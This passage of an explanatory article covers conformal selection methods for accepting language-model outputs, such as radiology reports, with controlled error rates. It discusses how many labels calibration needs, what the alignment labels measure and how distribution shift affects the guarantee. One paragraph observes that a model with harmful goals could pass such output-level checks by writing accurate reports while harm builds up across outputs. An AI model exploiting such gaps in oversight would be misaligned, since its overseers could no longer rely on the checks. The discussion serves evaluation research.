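| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant and irrelevant | 81 | 11% |

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol was at least 90% confident in every answer, so the rule would have filtered out nothing. The rule would have worked for Fable 5 on the same task, but adding irrelevant documents pushed the error share just over the target. The true error shares are probably lower, because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong for details such as writing "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

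Some models are underconfident instead, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*, so the rule would tend to accept too few of its answers. The benchmark also scored models on a measure that rewards honest probabilities. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence.

Fewer recent studies test the probability of "True" itself, and they disagree. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured how often this probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. On questions about tables, the figure was between 51% and 61% for three models. Gemini's probability of "True" scored 51%, while its stated confidence scored 81%. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the same kind of probability ranked correct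 answers well in conversations.

One source of error is the model's bias towards its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a group of wrong answers in which models had near-zero confidence when a user appeared to have written them, but up to 60% confidence when the model itself appeared to have written them.

### Tests on medical models

Ying Jin, who co-wrote Conformal Alignment, has since applied conformal selection to more capable medical models. Jin, Moon and Zitnik's *Act or Defer*, a preprint from February 2026, introduces a method called StratCP. It selects patients for whom a doctor can act on the model's prediction, while holding the FDR at 5%. In a second step, which Conformal Alignment lacks, it gives a prediction set of possible diagnoses for each remaining patient. It calibrates these sets only on labelled patients whom the same rule would also have deferred.

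Jin and colleagues tested StratCP on retinal images and on microscope slides of brain tumours. One task was to detect mutations in the IDH gene, which help to classify these tumours. Among the patients StratCP selected as having a mutation, 4.6% of the predictions were wrong. Standard conformal prediction, which acted whenever its set contained a single answer, had an error rate of 9.6%, nearly twice the target. Jin and Candès found the same problem with the HIV molecules.

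Standard conformal prediction did not always exceed the target error rate. In diagnosing 39 eye conditions, it selected 97.5 patients on average with an error rate of 4.0%, while StratCP selected 119.2 with an error rate of 4.8%. Here StratCP's advantage was that it selected more patients by allowing an error rate closer to the target.

The gap was largest when predicting which patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, would live at least 18 months. Of the patients StratCP selected, 95.4% lived that long, compared with 77.7% under a baseline called Top-1. StratCP also selected 36.6 patients on average, compared with 2.1 for standard conformal prediction.

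The comparison with Top-1 is weak evidence about confidence scores, because Top-1 gives every patient the most probable label, even when that probability is low, according to the team's poster, *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*. The poster also describes a baseline closer to the self-evaluation rule. This baseline adds labels until the model's own probabilities for them total more than 95%, and acts only if a single label is enough. The main reported results compare StratCP with Top-1 and standard conformal prediction instead.

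Jin and colleagues estimate that diagnosing glioblastoma, the most aggressive of these tumours, from slides alone would save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per case. They list trials on new patients as future work.

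## What must be true of the labelled data?

A user of Conformal Alignment has to trust the labelled cases rather than the confidence score. There must be enough labelled cases, their labels must measure what the user cares about, and they must come from the same population as the new cases. Theorem 3.1 requires only the last condition, but the guarantee is not worth having without the other two.

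### How many labels are enough?

Gui and colleagues tried reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 labelled examples and concluded that "a few hundred" give fairly high power. The FDR guarantee holds at any size, but with a small set the method selects too few outputs.

A short calculation shows how much too little. With $n$ calibration cases, no p-value can be lower than $1/(n+1)$, even for a report that scores above every bad calibration report. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule selects $k$ of $m$ new cases only if the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. Together these give

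$$\frac{k}{m} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha(n+1)}$$

The method therefore selects at least this share of the batch or nothing at all. In the main experiments, Gui and colleagues kept 30% of the labels for calibration, which leads to these minimum shares:

| Labels | Calibration cases | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 32% | 65% | Impossible |
| 500 | 150 | 7% | 13% | 66% |
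| 2,000 | 600 | 2% | 3% | 17% |

OPT-13B got about half of the trivia questions wrong. With 100 labels and a 5% target, the method would have to accept at least 65% of the answers whenever it accepted any, and more than a fifth of those would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. To keep the average error share at 5%, it would have to accept nothing in over three quarters of batches. Choi (2026) derives a general limit on power from this reasoning in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*.

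These shares assume the best case, in which no bad calibration report scores above the cutoff. Each one that does increases the minimum by its original amount. With 2,000 labels and a 5% target, five such reports raise the minimum from 3% to 20%.

"A few hundred" is therefore a fair summary for targets of 5% or 10%, if the model gets most of its outputs right. It does not fit the example in the paper's introduction, where 99% of the selected reports are good. With 500 labels, a hospital with that target could use either at least two thirds of its reports or none of them.

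Moving labels from training to calibration lowers the minimum but weakens the predictor. Gui and colleagues recommend using about 20% of the labels to tune the features and 30% to 50% for training, which leaves 30% to 50% for calibration.

### One calibration set, used for a year

A small calibration set also raises the risk that a hospital draws an unrepresentative one and keeps using it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, make this their main objection to how researchers promote conformal methods in medicine. Researchers usually emphasise that the theory holds for a calibration set of any size, but the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so it offers little assurance to a clinic that calibrates only once.

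They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a classifier sorted into nine types. They repeatedly calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage, using new labels each time. Average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed. But with 10 labels, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and a clinic using one of those calibrations would have continued to get that low coverage. With 200 labels, no calibration fell below 85%. A separate theorem applies to a single calibration set, but they found it informative only when the set is very large.

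Their experiment concerns coverage, but a rough calculation gives a similar result for the FDR. If a hospital has a 10% target and uses half of its reports, bad reports above the cutoff make up about 5% of all reports, or 7 or 8 of the 150 calibration cases. A count that small typically varies by two or three by chance, so the hospital's long-run error share could easily be 6% or 14%. With 600 calibration cases, the likely range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Gui and colleagues also found in their own runs that a larger reference set made both the error share and the power more stable.

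### Getting more out of the same labels

Conformal Alignment cannot train its predictor on the calibration labels, which is wasteful when labels are scarce. *ACS* (adaptive conformal selection), by Gui, Jin and two colleagues including Ren (2025), offers a way to use some of those labels twice.

The procedure starts with a predictor trained on a few labels. It shuffles the remaining labelled cases together with the new ones, then removes cases one at a time, beginning with the least promising. The label of each removed labelled case joins the training data. Removing a new case means rejecting it, but an expert can then label it and add it to the training data. The procedure periodically retrains the predictor and reorders the remaining cases. After each removal it estimates the share of errors among the new cases still in the pool, and it accepts them all and stops once the estimate is at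 most $\alpha$.

Changing an analysis after looking at the data normally invalidates a guarantee. The guarantee holds here because the analyst cannot tell the labelled bad cases still in the pool from the new ones, so no reordering can favour either group. The labelled bad cases that remain are therefore a fair guide to how many new bad cases remain.

Getting the expert labels takes a hospital no extra work, since the rejected reports go to a radiologist anyway. But the hospital has to wait for those readings before it can decide about the rest of the batch.

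Gui and colleagues repeated the earlier question-answering and X-ray experiments with 100, 500 or 1,000 labels, 1,000 new cases and a target FDR of 10%. ACS and the original method both kept the FDR within the target. ACS had higher power on both tasks, and expert labels raised it further. The gains were largest with 100 labels and with predictors that need a lot of data.

Part of that gain probably comes from how they divided the labels. Only 10% went to training the initial predictor, well under the 30% to 50% recommended in 2024. With 100 labels, the original method had to rank everything with a predictor trained on 10 examples, while ACS could keep learning.

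ACS has a minimum selection size too, because its error estimate also adds 1 to the count of bad labelled cases. With 100 labels, 70 of them held back, and a 10% target, it must accept at least 14% of the new cases or none.

### Does the label measure the right thing?

The guarantee covers whatever the alignment score measures. For the trivia questions, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as aligned if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

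In one of their examples, LLaMA-2 was asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the 1972 film *Cabaret*. It answered "Kit Kat Klub", which is right, but the reference answer was "KitKat". The two have no whole word in common, so the answer counted as not aligned. The alignment predictor gave it 0.505, above the cutoff of 0.388, so the method accepted the answer, and the evaluation recorded this as an error.

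Mistakes like this make the method look worse than it is, but labelling a wrong answer as correct is more dangerous. If the reference answer is "the solar system", the answer "the nervous system" shares two of its three words in order and scores 0.67, well above the threshold.

The X-ray criterion is also lenient. A program called CheXbert processes the model's report and the radiologist's, and marks each of 14 findings as positive or not. The model's report counts as aligned if at least 12 of the 14 marks agree. A report that describes a scan as normal can pass even if the patient has one abnormality, whatever it is. A finding gets the same mark whether the report lists it as uncertain, rules it out or doesn't mention it.

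A hospital that sets $\alpha$ at 5% under this criterion limits the share of selected reports that disagree with the radiologist on three or more findings, but not the share that miss a collapsed lung. If a further 4% of the selected reports pass the criterion but contain an error that matters, the real error share could be 9% without violating the theorem.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They call the choice of alignment score an open question, cite evidence that CheXbert's judgements can differ from those of human readers, and suggest trying the method with human labels. The theorem allows this because it works for any criterion fixed in advance. But human labels require more work. A hospital already has thousands of old scans with expert reports, and a program can score a model's reports against them with little effort. If radiologists have to judge each report instead, they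 need to do a few hundred readings, or thousands for a 1% target.

The word "aligned" can also mislead. In AI safety, alignment usually refers to whether a model's goals and conduct are what its developers and users intend. Gui and colleagues open their abstract with the need for outputs to "align with human values", but in a footnote they define alignment as a desired property of an output, which may vary with the context. In the experiments that property was word overlap or agreement on X-ray findings, so a model with harmful goals could pass by writing accurate reports. A user could choose a criterion closer to values, such as a human verdict on whether an answer is harmful, but the method would still judge outputs one at a time and miss harm that builds up over many acceptable ones.

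### When the new cases differ

Each p-value compares a new report with the bad reports in the calibration set. If bad reports at a second hospital tend to score higher than bad reports at the first, or are more common there, the p-values will be too small and the second hospital will accept too many errors. The user gets no warning of this, because the new cases have no labels.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured the effect on drug molecules. They used conformal selection to pick molecules with high lipophilicity (a tendency to dissolve in fat). All 832 test molecules in each run had core structures absent from the training data. They kept the model and test molecules the same and compared two calibration sets, one with 441 molecules that had familiar structures and the other with 428 that had new structures,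 like the test molecules.

At a 20% target, the FDR was 30.3% when calibrated on familiar molecules and 16.5% when calibrated on matched ones. The model was more accurate on familiar structures, so too few bad molecules in that calibration set had high scores. The FDR with familiar molecules also exceeded the 10% and 30% targets, while the results with matched molecules were consistent with the target at all three levels. The analysis was exploratory, with 18 runs, and the difference between the two sets was statistically clear only at the 20% target.

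However, the FDR makes matched calibration look better than it is. In a third of the matched runs at the 20% target, the method selected nothing, and each of those runs counts as having zero errors. Of all the molecules selected across the runs, 34% were bad with matched calibration, compared with 32% with mismatched calibration. Matched calibration would have given a chemist much shorter lists (16 molecules on average instead of 45) of about the same quality.

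Differences can also arise when the system changes but the cases stay the same. An updated model or a reworded prompt produces different reports from the same scans, so the old labels describe reports that the hospital no longer gets. Settings matter too, and operators often change them to save memory or speed up a service. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

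On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, prediction sets with a 90% target contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use. When the settings differed, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The drop was much smaller on other datasets, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule that predicts its size.

They measured coverage, not the FDR, but Conformal Alignment looks at least as vulnerable to a change in temperature. Many of its features measure how much 20 sampled answers agree, and a lower temperature makes answers agree more whether or not they are right. If an operator lowered the temperature after calibration, new wrong answers would tend to get higher predicted scores than the wrong answers in the calibration set did.

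A hospital can often correct for this kind of change with little work by running the new system on the old scans, scoring the new reports against the existing expert reports, and recalibrating. This works only if the new model did not see those scans in training. If radiologists judged the old reports by hand, they also have to judge the new ones. When settings vary in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate under every combination of settings and take the most cautious threshold. That restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. A move to a new hospital is harder to correct for, because the old scans no longer represent the patients.

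### Correcting for a new population

If the populations differ only in features that the hospital can observe, it can reweight the calibration cases. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives each case a weight $w(x)$, which is how many times as common its features are among the new cases as among the labelled ones. The p-value then uses these weights instead of simple counts.

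Suppose 20% of the labelled scans came from portable machines, but 60% of the new ones do. A portable scan then gets a weight of 3 and any other scan a weight of 0.5. Suppose the report on a new portable scan is compared with 100 calibration cases, and four of those cases have bad reports that score at least as high as the new one. Three of the four are portable scans. The ordinary p-value is 5/101, or 0.05. The weighted p-value is $(3 + 3 \times 3 + 0.5)/(100 + 3)$, or 0.12, so the new report is much less likely to pass.

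The weights also change how the p-values depend on one another, and the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule relies on the original dependence. Jin and Candès therefore replace the rule with a procedure that computes a separate threshold for each new case from an auxiliary set of p-values. This procedure controls the FDR in finite samples if the weights are correct and if cases with the same features are equally likely to be bad in both populations.

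A user can estimate the weights without new labels by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and converting its probabilities into weights, though errors in the classifier weaken the guarantee. The second condition is the main difficulty, because a user cannot tell from unlabelled cases whether the model makes more mistakes on new scans that look the same as the old ones.

In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Jiahao Ai and Ren (2024) reweight for the observable part of the shift and protect against the worst case for the rest. The user must state a limit $\rho$ on how far the outcomes can change for cases with the same features. If the probability of any outcome can move by at most 5 percentage points, for example, the method aims for 95% coverage to secure 90%. This loses less precision than an earlier approach that guarded against the worst case for both parts together.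 But the user has to guess $\rho$, because the data cannot supply it, and the guarantee depends on that guess. The method produces prediction intervals, so a hospital would need a further step to turn it into FDR-controlled selection.

Choi considers a change in how common bad cases are, with their scores distributed as before. If a share $p$ of the labelled population is bad and a share $r$ of the new one, the FDR in large samples can reach

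$$r \times \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{p}\right)$$

If the target is 10% and bad cases make up 20% of the labelled cases and 80% of the new ones, the bound is 40%. This is a worst case, but Choi proves that some scores come arbitrarily close to it. By the same result, the guarantee still holds if bad cases are at least as common in the labelled population as in the new one, so a hospital is safer calibrating on difficult scans than on easy ones.

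A user can remove the dependence on $p$ by dividing by the number of bad calibration cases instead of the number of all calibration cases, but this lowers the resolution. If 36 of 150 calibration cases are bad, the minimum selection at a 5% target rises from 13% of the batch to 54%.

This version still assumes that bad cases have the same distribution of scores in both populations, and a small violation can push the FDR far above its target. Choi constructs an example with 999 bad calibration cases and 2,000 new cases, of which 80% are bad. If 1.5% of the new bad cases score above everything else, the FDR is at least 82% when the target is 10%. The example is extreme because every good case gets the lowest score, but a new kind of error that the predictor scores highly would also raise the FDR, though by less.

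The safest remedy is to label a random sample from the new population and calibrate on that alone. The old labels can still train the predictor, so the whole new sample can be used for calibration. With 100 new labels and a 5% target, the minimum selection is 20% of the batch, compared with 65% for a hospital that has to divide 100 labels between training and calibration. Choi also examines adding the old bad cases to the new sample. Without an assumption about how the old cases score, keeping the guarantee requires a correction so strict that the combined set never selects anything the new sample alone would not.

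The sample has to be random. The hospital cannot reuse the readings its radiologists make in normal operation, because those cover only the reports that the method rejected.
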